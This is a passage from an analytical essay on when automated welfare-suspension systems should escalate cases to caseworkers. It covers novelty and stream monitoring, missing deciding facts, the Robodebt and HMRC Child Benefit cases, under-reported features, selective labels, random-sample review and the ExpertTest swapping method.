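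Hendrycks and Gimpel's results give some idea of how well this works, although they didn't test it on administrative records. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum softmax probability separated familiar photographs from random noise with an AUROC of 0.97, and from photographs of scenes with 0.95. A model trained on film reviews also reached 0.95 when the unfamiliar texts were product reviews. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For a model trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper writing. An agency could have the same trouble if a new form asked for monthly instead of weekly income, because many of the affected claimants would just look better off.

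A high novelty score doesn't show what has changed. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that several standard scores were good at detecting altered or unfamiliar images but much worse at identifying the kind of change. This matters for escalation because a faulty import should go to a technician and a claimant from a new scheme to a caseworker.

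An advantage of novelty scores over confidence scores is that they don't need past errors to learn from. If a family telephones the helpline 40 times in a week, a novelty score can flag the calls even if no one has recorded a wrong suspension after such a pattern. But the calls have to be in the record, and the threshold that flags them will also flag people whose records are unusual for harmless reasons.

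### Monitoring the whole stream

A change that is invisible in one case may show up across many. The typicality test from 2019 can take a batch of M cases and flag it if

|(1/M) Σ_m (−log d(x_m)) − H| > ε,

where H is the average of −log d(x) over the training data. To choose ε, the designer draws many batches of the same size from ordinary cases held out of training and measures how much their averages vary. Larger batches vary less, so the test can detect smaller shifts.

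Suppose the agency considers 5,000 claimants a month, and about 500 of them have the record from the welfare example. Ten of those 500 have a seriously ill child. During a severe flu outbreak, the number with this record rises to 600, and all of the extra 100 have a seriously ill child. No individual record is novel, but an increase of 100 is easy to notice because the monthly count normally varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 21.

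Such an alarm would be useful because only about 79% of suspensions in the group would now be correct, while the confidence score, calibrated on earlier months, would still be about 95%. The agency could stop automatic suspensions for this record until it found the cause, although it could not tell from the alarm which 110 of the 600 claimants had a sick child.

The agency should monitor counts of common records as well as the average in the typicality test. The average does not change if one record becomes less common and another with the same density becomes more common by the same amount. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can also miss a new distribution whose typical inputs all fall within the typical range of the old one.

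Even a perfect monitor of the records would miss some changes. Suppose a bus strike had been causing 100 missed appointments a month and ended just as the flu began. The number of claimants with this record would stay at 500, but the share with a seriously ill child would rise from 2% to 22%. The distribution of x would not change, only the distribution of u among people with that x.

Jaziri and colleagues extend an earlier proof about this kind of failure. If two distributions of inputs produce the same distribution of a test score, a test that uses only that score is equally likely to raise an alarm under either. The same reasoning applies when the full case consists of x and u but the monitor receives only x. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary months would also raise an alarm in 1% of months like the one in which the strike ended.

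Monitoring outcomes could reveal changes that monitoring the records would miss. In both versions of the flu example, more families would have grounds for appeal, so the rate of reversed suspensions might rise after a few weeks or months. But a change in stakes alone, such as landlords starting to evict tenants after one missed payment, might not affect either the records or the reversal rate.

All these monitors detect departures from a baseline. In an ordinary month, ten of the 500 claimants with this record have a seriously ill child, and if that has been true since the agency began collecting data, the baseline already includes them.

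## Listing the deciding facts that the record lacks

No score or monitor computed from the records can show which deciding facts the records lack, so someone has to identify those facts by starting from the decision. For a benefit suspension, they can list the facts that would lead a good caseworker to keep paying, then check which of them the model receives. A lawyer, a caseworker and someone who knows the database can do most of this without statistics.

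### Comparing a decision with its record

The comparison has four steps:

1. List every fact that the law, the agency's policy or an experienced caseworker would treat as decisive, including grounds for discretion and hardship.
2. For each fact, find out whether a field holds it, who fills that field in, when they do so, and what an empty field means.
3. Note who knows the fact, such as the claimant, a caseworker, a school, a doctor or another agency.
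4. Mark the facts that no list will anticipate.

The law is the natural place to start, but its most important words are often the vaguest. A rule might allow a suspension unless the claimant had "good cause" for missing an appointment. No database has a field for good cause, so the list has to include what has counted as good cause before, such as an illness, a bereavement or a letter that never arrived. Successful appeals help because each one identifies a fact that changed the outcome.

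The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an inquiry into Australia's automated recovery of welfare debts, made several recommendations that would help in compiling such a list. It called for officials to track significant tribunal decisions and consult front-line staff about new programmes. It also called for the payments agency to document, for each compliance programme, which vulnerable people it might affect and how staff would deal with them.

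The list should include facts that only raise the stakes, such as rent arrears. A lawyer asked for grounds to reverse a suspension might leave them out.

An empty field can mean that the answer is no, that nobody asked, or that the information has not arrived yet. If the database stores all three as the same blank or zero, the model has to treat them alike.

The table applies the four steps to the hypothetical suspension for one missed appointment.

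| Deciding fact | Field in the record | Who fills it in, and when | What an empty field means | Who knows the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant missed the appointment | Missed appointments | Front desk, same day | Claimant came, or nobody logged the absence | Claimant, front desk |
| Appointment letter arrived | Date letter sent | Mailing system, on dispatch | No letter went out | Claimant |
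| Child is seriously ill | None | – | – | Parents, hospital, school, perhaps the department that pays a care allowance |
| Claimant is behind with the rent | None | – | – | Claimant, landlord |
| Claimant cannot cope with official letters | Hardship flag | Caseworker, if the claimant mentions it | No difficulty, nobody asked, or the flag expired | Claimant, doctor, support worker |
| Something nobody thought of | None | – | – | Probably the claimant |

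The second row shows why it helps to check what a field records. "Date letter sent" shows that the agency posted something, but not that the claimant knew about the appointment. The last column helps with choosing a remedy. The agency may be able to link its records to the care allowance file, but it will probably have to ask the claimant about the rent.

The final row stands for cases like Meehl's broken leg. To estimate how many there are, the agency can build its list from half of its past successful appeals and test it on the other half. If a listed fact decided 40 of the 50 appeals in the second half, the list missed whatever decided the other ten. This figure is only a rough guide because people who never appeal may have different problems, and an accurate count of the affected cases requires a sample. But a designer who finds ten such misses in 50 appeals should not expect a few more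 fields to fix the escalation rule.

### Robodebt's missing fortnights

Australia's Department of Human Services used a system popularly known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments made through Centrelink, its welfare programme. Glenn (2017) investigated the system as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman after receiving many complaints, and reported the findings in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. Robodebt compared the earnings claimants had reported to Centrelink with those employers had reported to the tax office. If a claimant didn't respond or left gaps, the system filled in the missing earnings with a fortnightly average of the tax office figure.

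The deciding fact was how much the person had earned each fortnight. Amy Schneider of Economic Justice Australia, which campaigns on social security law, explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the law required the actual fortnightly amount. The tax data held a total for a longer period.

Suppose a casual worker was on an employer's books for a full year and earned A$26,000, all of it in the first 13 fortnights. She then claimed benefits for the other 13 and truthfully reported no income. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Someone who did earn A$1,000 every fortnight and reported nothing would have the same tax record.

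Employers knew the real figures, and the department had legal powers to get them. It stopped using those powers and made claimants responsible for providing the evidence, sometimes for work they had done several years earlier. Glenn lists this change among the main sources of the system's efficiency. The department had investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, and it expected about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17.

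Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate given what the department knew at the time of each decision, but he warned that incomplete information could affect the amounts. Someone auditing the casual worker's debt against the tax record would also find no arithmetic mistake. They would find the error only by comparing the record with what the law requires.

Listing a missing fact helps only if someone with authority over the system acts on it. Schneider notes that many first-tier tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, but the Robodebt scheme continued until 2019.

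Robodebt also shows that an empty field can affect how much a person owes. The department added a 10% recovery fee to a debt unless the person had a reasonable excuse for misreporting their income. At first, the system charged the fee automatically if the person had not made contact, so a missing explanation counted as having no excuse. Manthorpe (2019), the next Ombudsman, found in a follow-up report, *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, that the fee applied to about 71% of debts between July 2016 and January 2017. The department then began to assume that anyone who got in touch before it raised the debt had an excuse. From February 2017 to October 2018, the fee applied to about 37% of debts.

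The department still charged people who did not respond to its letters or calls, since they had provided no evidence of an excuse. Some of them could have been too ill to answer. To correct earlier fees, the department sent 114,653 letters telling people that they could ask for a review. Of the recipients, 4,857 made contact and 707 (0.6%) requested a review. Others may also have had an excuse, because the letters went by ordinary post or email without read receipts, and Manthorpe thought they should have explained that personal circumstances could affect the fee.

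### The vulnerability indicator

Centrelink staff could record hardship by adding a vulnerability indicator to a person's file. The indicator warned colleagues of difficulties that might affect the person's ability to meet their mutual obligations, which are conditions, such as looking for work, that come with some welfare payments.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the Royal Commission explains that staff generally add indicators based on what people tell them, and that disclosure is voluntary in most cases.

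According to Schneider, people with certain indicators should have been excluded from the automated scheme or given more help. In 2017, Glenn said the plan was for staff to assist anyone identified as vulnerable by completing the review for them or helping them use the system. He recommended that the department include more people in this group.

Schneider writes that, in practice, staff applied the indicators inconsistently and the indicators often "lapsed", leaving very vulnerable people subject to the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended removing any feature that let an indicator expire automatically. A file might therefore lack an indicator because the person had no difficulties or had not mentioned them, because the caseworker had not recorded them, or because the indicator had expired.

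Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, gave parliament a longer list of people who had received no extra support when the scheme began. It included homeless people, people fleeing domestic violence, people in full-time residential care and people with intellectual or physical impairments (Department of Social Services transcript, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Shorten was attacking the previous government, so this is a partisan account of the Commission's findings.

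In recommendation 11.2, the Commission asked Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, to use an indicator for anyone whose circumstances are likely to affect their capacity to deal with any compliance activity, whether or not their payment carries mutual obligations. Debt letters can reach people who have no such obligations, including people who left the benefit system years ago. Staff have little reason to record these people's difficulties if the indicator is designed for managing job-search conditions.

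Under Recommendation 11.3, staff would contact the person before removing an indicator, and would remove it only if the person, or evidence about them, confirmed that the vulnerability had ended. The agency could then no longer treat its own failure to check as evidence that the person had recovered.

The Australian Government accepted both recommendations. Its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024) lists 11.2 as implemented and 11.3 as ongoing. On 11.2, the government had cautioned that agencies may not always be able to identify every relevant circumstance themselves. On 11.3, it had described its staff guidance and its practice of keeping notes on file, but had not committed to ending automatic expiry.

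An accurate flag protects people only if the escalation rule takes it into account. The Commission therefore also recommended that the agency document the criteria for excluding anyone from a compliance process and, where possible, include the exclusion mechanism in the technical specification. The government still listed this work as ongoing in November 2024.

### Why some people's records have more gaps

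Records lack more facts about some people than others. A family that uses public clinics and receives several benefits has a long file, while a family that pays for private care may have almost nothing on record about its health. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies how this affects a model's predictions. Its main example is the United States, where government agencies routinely have medical claims for people on public insurance but not for those with private insurance.

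The privately insured person's missing treatment often appears in the data as a zero. Someone who had 12 therapy sessions through private insurance can have the same entry as someone who had none, and no marker shows which zero is false. Akpinar and colleagues write the recorded value as

x = z × ξ,

where z is the true value and ξ is 1 if the value reached the file and 0 if it did not. The chance that ξ equals 1 differs between groups.

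A made-up example shows how this changes what a zero means. Suppose 2% of children had a hospital stay last year, and a share m of those stays reached the welfare agency's file. Among families whose record shows no stay, the proportion who actually had one is

0.02 × (1 − m) / (1 − 0.02m).

This is 0.2% for families using public hospitals, where m is 0.9, and 1.8% for families using private hospitals, where m is 0.1. The agency therefore learns almost nothing from the zero when a family uses private hospitals. If the two groups are equally large, a model that can't distinguish them will estimate about 1% for both. That is five times the true figure for families using public hospitals and a little over half the true figure for those using private ones.

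Akpinar and colleagues first analysed the problem mathematically, for outcomes that are a linear function of the true features. If the true features have the same distribution in both groups, a regression trained on under-reported data gives the affected field too small a coefficient, because the zeros now include people with high true values and the field predicts less. The model shifts some of the weight to complete fields that are correlated with the affected one.

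They then tried it on real features, including 2018 census data on Californians' incomes and the COMPAS data, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. They generated outcomes from a linear formula so they knew the correct answer. They replaced between 0% and 90% of the values in one numeric field with zeros, for one group at a time, and compared who received the highest predictions.

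When the false zeros were in education or weekly working hours, the model placed too few members of the affected group at the top. This happened whether the affected group was men or women, and more false zeros generally made the disparity larger. False zeros in the number of prior convictions in COMPAS had the same effect. The theory also allows the opposite result, for example when the affected field is negatively correlated with other important fields. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so these experiments show what under-reporting can do but not how common it is.

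Who loses out depends on what happens to the people selected. If selection leads to a child-welfare investigation, families who rely on public services get more scrutiny because the government knows more about them. Akpinar and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks, who criticized a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on these grounds. People with sparse records may miss out if selection instead leads to a protective review before a suspension.

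The usual repairs for missing data worked poorly. When the researchers dropped weekly working hours from the census data, the model over-selected women because it could no longer account for their shorter reported hours, which averaged about 35 a week compared with about 40 for men. When they replaced every zero in the prior-conviction data with an estimate, many true zeros became positive numbers, and the model over-selected the affected group. Training only on people with non-zero entries recovered the correct coefficients but made the disparity worse, since the model still made predictions from false zeros.

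Akpinar and colleagues had some success with methods designed for the problem. One adjusts the training for the share of true values that reach the file. Another replaces each recorded zero, at prediction time, with the average true value among people whose record shows zero. Both require an estimate of m, which an agency might get from outside data such as private insurers' claims. But the second method gives the same replacement to everyone in a group who has a recorded zero, so it can correct the group's average risk without showing which families had a child in hospital.

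Adding more people to the training data is a different remedy, and it may not help much. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group from the training data. To their surprise, a standard measure of fairness between groups hardly changed in any of their datasets. This doesn't show that representation never matters, but it suggests that an agency worried about thin files should check which fields are empty before it collects more records of the same kind.

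Even temporary gaps in records can distort an audit. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examines healthcare records in which patients' race and ethnicity are reported late, at rates that vary widely between groups. The delays affected estimates of disparities in care, especially for individual states and medical practices, and conventional methods of filling in the missing entries were of limited help. A welfare agency that checks its suspensions by ethnic group each month could have the same problem.

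### The case against recording everything

Adding the missing fields is sometimes the right answer. A reliable field for a child in hospital would let the agency in the suspension example find the 200 affected families without reviewing the other 9,800.

But to fill in that field, the agency would have to ask all 10,000 claimants about their children's health, and 9,800 families would disclose it for no benefit. Other organisations would also have access to the information. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Services Australia makes its notes about people's circumstances accessible to its service delivery partners. A woman who has left a violent partner, for example, has good reason to care who can open her file.

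Many methods for making algorithms fairer require demographic data. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) challenge the idea that clever techniques and enough data can overcome discrimination. They argue that these techniques largely ignore who governs the data and the wider oppression involved in categorising people. They are concerned with categories such as race more than hospital stays, but a hardship field also sorts people into categories that an agency can later use for other purposes.

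Stigma makes answers to sensitive questions less reliable. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia avoid language and conduct that reinforce the shame people feel about needing support. Someone who is ashamed may tick "no" when asked about mental illness or debt. Akpinar and colleagues describe the same problem in health surveys, where stigma leads some participants to falsely deny things such as smoking during pregnancy. Adding a field can therefore create false zeros, perhaps most often among the people it was meant to protect.

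Recorded facts also go out of date, as when a child leaves hospital or a tenant catches up with their rent. An agency that never deletes flags will review some cases unnecessarily, but one that deletes them after six months will miss people whose difficulties continue.

These two mistakes don't cost the same. At the earlier figure of £300 per wrongful suspension, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance that the suspension is wrong is above 10%. If only 30% of the children flagged as seriously ill six months ago are still ill, suspension would be wrong for all of their families and for 3% of the others, or about 32% overall. The old flag therefore still justifies a review. This supports the Commission's view that indicators should stay until someone checks them, at least when a flag only sends a case to a person. A flag that stopped a payment or triggered an investigation would need stricter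 rules.

Finally, some circumstances don't fit into a form field. Carney (2018), in *Vulnerability*, welcomes the concept of vulnerability for drawing attention to relationships as well as individuals, but considers it "too capacious and ill-defined" to deliver substantive reform of social security law. A tick-box marked "vulnerable" has the same weakness, because it can cover both a man who can't read English and a woman whose son has just died, who need different things from a caseworker. Replacing it with 50 specific boxes would make the form harder to complete for the people who struggle most with forms.

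The harm may not exist yet when the person fills in the form. The Tasmanian Times quotes a passage from Glenn's report warning that some people may become vulnerable because of the debt process itself. The department could not have recorded that vulnerability by asking more questions earlier.

An agency therefore has to choose which facts to record routinely. The best ones decide many cases, change slowly and are things people don't mind disclosing, such as needing an interpreter. A child's illness can come on suddenly, so it makes more sense to ask about it when the agency is considering a suspension.

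## Measuring how many affected cases go through unreviewed

A list of missing facts doesn't show how many people each one affects. Having a seriously ill child might change the right decision for 2% of the claimants whose payments stop automatically, or for 0.02%, and an agency would need very different escalation rules in each case. The agency can estimate the share by having staff review a random sample of the decisions that the system was confident about. If caseworkers used to make the decisions, it can also test whether they relied on facts that the record lacks. The figures that agencies normally monitor can't replace either method.

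### What the usual figures leave out

An agency checking an automated system will probably look at its accuracy, a calibration plot and the results of the cases it escalated. All three can look good while the system wrongly suspends payments to 200 families.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the recorded outcome. A suspension is usually recorded as correct unless someone has successfully challenged it. A calibration plot groups cases by confidence score and shows the share of correct decisions in each group. It uses the same recorded outcomes, so both measures usually miss wrong suspensions that nobody has successfully challenged.

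The error rate among escalated cases comes from people who read the files, but they didn't read the files of cases that went through unreviewed. Suppose the system escalated another 1,000 suspensions with an average confidence of 80%, and caseworkers reversed 200 of them. The score would appear accurate, and the caseworkers would appear to be catching mistakes. But the system chose those 1,000 cases because their scores were low, so the reversals don't measure errors among the 10,000 cases with high scores.

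### Who appeals

Successful appeals are good evidence of what can go wrong but a poor way to count errors. In the suspension example, 494 of the 10,000 suspensions are wrong: 200 for families with a seriously ill child and 294 for other claimants. Suppose 30% of the other claimants appeal successfully but only 10% of the families do, because the parents spend their days at the hospital. The agency then counts 88 errors among other claimants and 20 among the families. It puts the error rate at 1.1% when it is really 4.9%, and it attributes 19% of the errors to a child's illness when the true share is 40%. Scaling up the count of successful appeals could correct the total number of errors, but not the share attributed to illness.

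HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had this problem in 2025 with Child Benefit, which parents can lose if they move abroad. HMRC used airline travel data to identify claimants who seemed to have left, suspended payments to 23,794 of them and asked them to prove they still lived in the UK. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, examined the exercise in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The travel data included cancelled trips and omitted return journeys by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border. HMRC said that staff made each suspension manually, but they relied heavily on the data. In a pilot, staff had first checked tax records for signs of a job in the UK, but HMRC had since dropped that check.

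By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed that 8,829 of the claimants were eligible and had cleared another 5,327 after restoring a version of the employment check. These two groups were 59% of the people whose payments it had suspended. Yet HMRC noted that complaints about its Child Benefit checks had not risen, and it had paid compensation to only 51 people. Even if all 51 were eligible, that is less than 0.4% of the two groups combined.

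Telephone calls gave an earlier warning. The number of calls equalled 4% of open enquiries in the week beginning 15 September and 13% two weeks later. HMRC recognised in mid-October that it had to act. An agency should therefore monitor calls as well as formal complaints, although claimants also need time and confidence to call.

The count of wrongful suspensions also changed over time. In November 2025, HMRC told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it had restored more than 3,600 payments, or about 15% of those suspended. By January the figure was about 17,000, or 71%, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). HMRC then found recording errors and lowered the number of eligible claimants to 13,700, according to a summary of its letter to the committee, Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit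 compliance exercise* (2026).

Even the latest figures may contain mistakes in both directions. HMRC let some people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence. PublicTechnology reports that HMRC treated other claimants as having left the country because they did not respond to letters or calls. Some probably had left, but a parent staying with a child in hospital might not have answered either, and the data would show the same outcome for both.

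### Outcomes that the decision hides

Some outcomes are missing because of the decision itself. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge grants bail. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where a label is the recorded outcome of a case.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes advising a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve small loans. The data showed whether borrowers repaid the loans that loan officers had approved, including those the model would have refused. There was no repayment data for loans that the officers had refused but the model would have approved, because those loans were never made.

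An analyst might estimate the missing outcomes from the repayment rate of approved applicants with the same record. This works only if the officers had no unrecorded reason for treating the applicants differently. If they refused one because of something she mentioned in conversation, the approved applicants are a poor guide to whether she would have repaid. D'Amour calls such unrecorded factors "intangibles" and explains that they prevent an unbiased estimate of the missing outcomes.

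Without further assumptions, the analyst can only calculate a range. Suppose the officers refused 100 of 1,000 applicants whom the model would have approved. If all 100 would have defaulted, the model makes 100 more mistakes on them than the officers did. If all 100 would have repaid, it makes 100 fewer. The difference between the two error rates is therefore uncertain by 20 percentage points. The general formula for the width of the range is

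(1 + ℓ) × P(officers refuse, model approves),

where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower divided by the cost of lending to a bad one. D’Amour is commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show how to narrow the range with a randomised trial of two human-run systems, such as officers with and without AI assistance. Each system approves some applicants that the other would refuse, so the trial reveals more outcomes.

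Other methods also depend on differences between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a person whose outcome is missing under one decision-maker might have had a recorded outcome under another. But an automated rule gives everyone with the same record the same decision, so it removes the variation this method needs.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only partial answers when the decision-maker has information that isn't in the record. Its exact estimates assume that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same record, which is false when unrecorded context influenced the decision. The model's confidence can't replace the missing outcomes either. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out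 that methods based on an algorithm's assessment of its own accuracy don't directly apply, because that accuracy can't be checked on the unlabelled cases.

The suspension example is easier than lending in one respect, because the agency can ask whether a claimant's child was ill on the day of the appointment, regardless of its decision. In lending, whether an applicant would have repaid a loan she never received is hypothetical.

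### Reviewing a random sample

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* discusses a related problem, in which recorded diagnoses may be wrong more often for some groups than others. It concludes that observational data alone cannot reveal such bias, and suggests consulting experts or examining part of the data in more detail. A welfare agency can similarly examine a random sample of the decisions it was about to let through.

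The sample has to include the decisions with the highest scores, since nobody reviews those. For each case, a caseworker contacts the claimant, goes through the list of deciding facts and asks whether there is anything else the agency should know. The caseworker then records whether the decision should change, which fact changes it, and how much harm a wrong decision would do. The agency should delay any suspension until the review is over, so that no family loses money while its case is under review.

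HMRC took some of these steps when it restarted its checks in March 2026. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week at first, had a separate team check how staff handled every case, and made follow-up calls to claimants. These checks covered people the travel data had already flagged, so they could measure mistakes among them but not among claimants the data had missed.

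Suppose the agency reviews 600 of its 10,000 suspensions and finds 12 families with a seriously ill child. The estimate is 12/600, or 2%. A 95% interval shows how far chance in the draw could have moved that figure. Wilson's formula, a standard choice for small percentages, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share found in the sample, n is the number of cases reviewed and z is 1.96. It gives a range of about 1.1% to 3.5%, so there could be anywhere from 115 to 345 affected families among the 10,000.

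The table shows how the interval narrows with larger samples that also find a rate of 2%.

| Cases reviewed | Affected cases found | 95% interval | Cost at £30 a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 0.7% to 5.7% | £4,500 |
| 300 | 6 | 0.9% to 4.3% | £9,000 |
| 600 | 12 | 1.1% to 3.5% | £18,000 |
| 2,400 | 48 | 1.5% to 2.6% | £72,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many reviews. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so an agency with a million suspensions would learn about as much from 600 reviews as an agency with 10,000 suspensions would.

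There may be many affected cases even if a sample contains none. When 1% of claimants are affected, the chance that 300 random reviews find none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 reviews therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%, or 100 families among 10,000. Dividing 3 by the number of cases reviewed gives a quick estimate of this limit.

Random review costs £1,500 for each affected family it finds, which is no cheaper than reviewing every case. But for £18,000, the agency can estimate how many of the 9,400 cases it did not review are affected, and then decide whether the problem justifies reviewing particular groups of cases.

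Regular sampling can also detect changes that monitoring the records would miss. In the earlier example of a flu outbreak that began just as a bus strike ended, the share of missed appointments due to a seriously ill child rose from 2% to 22% while the records stayed the same. If the agency reviewed 50 of these cases each month, it would normally find about one affected family, but about 11 during the outbreak. An alarm set to go off at five or more affected families would do so in about one of every 300 ordinary months and would miss an outbreak of this size less than 1% of the time.

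### Incomplete answers

These calculations assume that a reviewer who contacts an affected family always discovers the illness. If reviewers discover only a share d of the relevant circumstances, then on average

observed rate = d × true rate.

If the true rate is 2% and d is one half, reviewers will find about six families in 600 reviews instead of 12. The agency will estimate a rate of 1%, with an interval of 0.5% to 2.2%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the families reviewers miss, so a larger sample would only make the agency more certain of the wrong figure. With the same d, finding 12 families in 600 reviews would imply a true rate of about 4%, and finding none in 300 would be compatible with a rate as high as about 2%.

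The agency can estimate d by having a second caseworker review the same cases without seeing the first one's notes. Suppose each finds six affected families, three of them the same. The second caseworker found half of the first one's families, which suggests that d is about one half and that the sample contains about 6 × 6 / 3 = 12 affected families. This is rough with such small numbers, and it assumes that the families one caseworker misses are no harder for the other to find. If neither can reach parents who don't answer the telephone, the estimated number of families will still be too low.

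Families who don't respond can distort the result even more. Suppose 480 of the 600 claimants respond and 12 of them have a seriously ill child. Counting the other 120 as unaffected gives 2%, but if all 120 were affected, the rate would be 22%. The true rate is probably much closer to the lower figure, though a family in crisis may well be less likely to reply. If the rate among those who didn't reply is twice the 2.5% found among those who did, the overall rate is 3%. To find out, the agency could choose 30 of the 120 at random and try harder to reach them, for instance by visiting or asking a support worker who knows them. It should report the remaining claimants as unknown.

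### Testing whether people use side information

A review can take months to organise, but an agency that is considering automation may already have thousands of human decisions on file. The swapping test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, which Alur and colleagues call ExpertTest, can use these decisions. Its null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's decision and X is the record. In words, among cases with the same record, the expert's decision gives no information about the outcome.

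The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases, starting with those whose records are most alike, and use each case only once.
2. Calculate the loss, such as the share of the experts' decisions that turned out to be wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions but leave the records and outcomes where they are. Then calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled datasets with a lower loss than the real one, breaking ties at random.

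If the two records in a pair are identical and the null hypothesis is true, the swapped decisions are as likely as the real ones. The real loss should then be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of shuffled losses, so a very low p-value would be unlikely.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, seen at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The record consisted of the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, and the decision was whether to hospitalise the patient. An adverse outcome meant the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

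Judged by accuracy alone, the physicians did not do well. They hospitalised 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and their decisions were right for 55%. Hospitalising everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%. The physicians hospitalised 99% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, and the score rule would have hospitalised 98%.

The swap results were much more favourable to the physicians. Swapping the two patients' decisions would have made the decisions worse in 66 of the 1,808 pairs and better in four. A swap changed nothing in the other 1,738 because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the physicians had used only the nine inputs, the 70 informative pairs should have split about evenly, like 70 tosses of a fair coin. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can produce,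 but the chance of four or fewer heads in 70 tosses is less than one in a trillion.

In 265 of the pairs, the two records were similar but not identical, which could have caused a false alarm. In a simulation where experts used only the record, the test wrongly reported side information every time the researchers paired up all 500 cases, because the records in many pairs were too different. The better evidence from the hospitals is therefore the 1,000 closest pairs, in which the two records were identical. Swapping made the decisions worse in 42 of these pairs and better in two.

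Even identical pairs don't show what the physicians knew. Alur and colleagues mention one possibility, blood-thinning medication, which can worsen bleeding. It is not an input to the score and may be missing from the patient's electronic record, but a physician can ask about it. Physicians may also simply have used the exact values of measurements such as blood pressure, which the score groups into bands. When the researchers paired patients by exact values, swapping made decisions worse in 36 of the 1,000 closest pairs and better in six, so the exact values probably don't account for the whole result. Those pairs were very close, but none was identical.

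### What ExpertTest cannot measure

A positive result shows that the experts have useful side information, but not how many cases it affects. The 70 informative pairs contain 140 patients, but this is not an estimate of how many patients have a fact missing from their records. A negative result does not prove that the record is complete, because caseworkers who never ask about children's health would not know about a child's unrecorded illness.

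The test also needs a recorded outcome for each case. Suppose caseworkers had decided the 10,000 suspensions by hand. They kept paying half of the families with a seriously ill child, and 1% of everyone else for reasons unrelated to whether a suspension was right. Among 5,000 pairs, about 97 swaps would make the decisions worse and four would make them better, so the test would easily detect the side information. But each of those pairs includes a claimant whose payment continued. That claimant would have no suspension to appeal, so the agency would have no outcome for them unless someone went back and asked.

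Missing outcomes were less of a problem in the hospital study. A specialist usually decided whether a hospitalised patient needed an urgent procedure, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. But they would have counted anyone who went to a different hospital system as safely discharged, which could make the physicians look better informed than they were.

Another assumption is that the decision does not affect the outcome. In their later study, Alur and colleagues defend this for medical triage by arguing that a physician's decision doesn't change how severe the patient's condition is at that moment. The defence is weaker for outcomes over the next 30 days, since hospital care may prevent some deaths. It would fail for a welfare agency that used eviction as its outcome, because stopping a payment can lead to eviction. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) argues that many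 prediction methods wrongly treat decisions and outcomes as independent.

Long records also make pairing difficult, because with hundreds of fields, few pairs are close enough for a fair comparison. An analyst can instead pair cases that have the same model score. Alur and colleagues also tried this, and 71 swaps made decisions worse while five made them better. This test is narrower because it shows only that the physicians knew something the score did not reflect, which could include facts already in the record.

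Finally, ExpertTest detects information about outcomes, not about stakes. Suppose a caseworker is lenient with claimants who are behind with the rent, because a mistake could cost them their homes. If rent arrears have no bearing on whether a suspension is correct, the test will treat her leniency as random variation. The result might appear to support automating her job, although she has been protecting the people with the most to lose. A random review can estimate how many such claimants there are if the reviewers ask about harm as well as correctness. If 30 of 600 reviewed claimants are behind with the rent, the estimate is 5%, or 500 of the 10,000 claimants, with a range of about 350 to 700.

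## Choosing which groups of cases a person must review

No rule computed from the record can pick out the 200 families in the suspension example, but a rule can send their whole group of 10,000 cases to a caseworker. Reviewing that many cases to reach 200 makes sense only if wrongful suspensions hurt those families badly enough and caseworkers prevent enough of the harm.

### Weighing errors by their harm

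Suppose an ordinary wrongful suspension counts as a harm of 1, one that affects a family with a seriously ill child counts as 50, and a review counts as 0.5. If an ordinary mistake still costs £300, a review now costs £150 instead of £30, perhaps because caseworkers need several attempts to reach each claimant.

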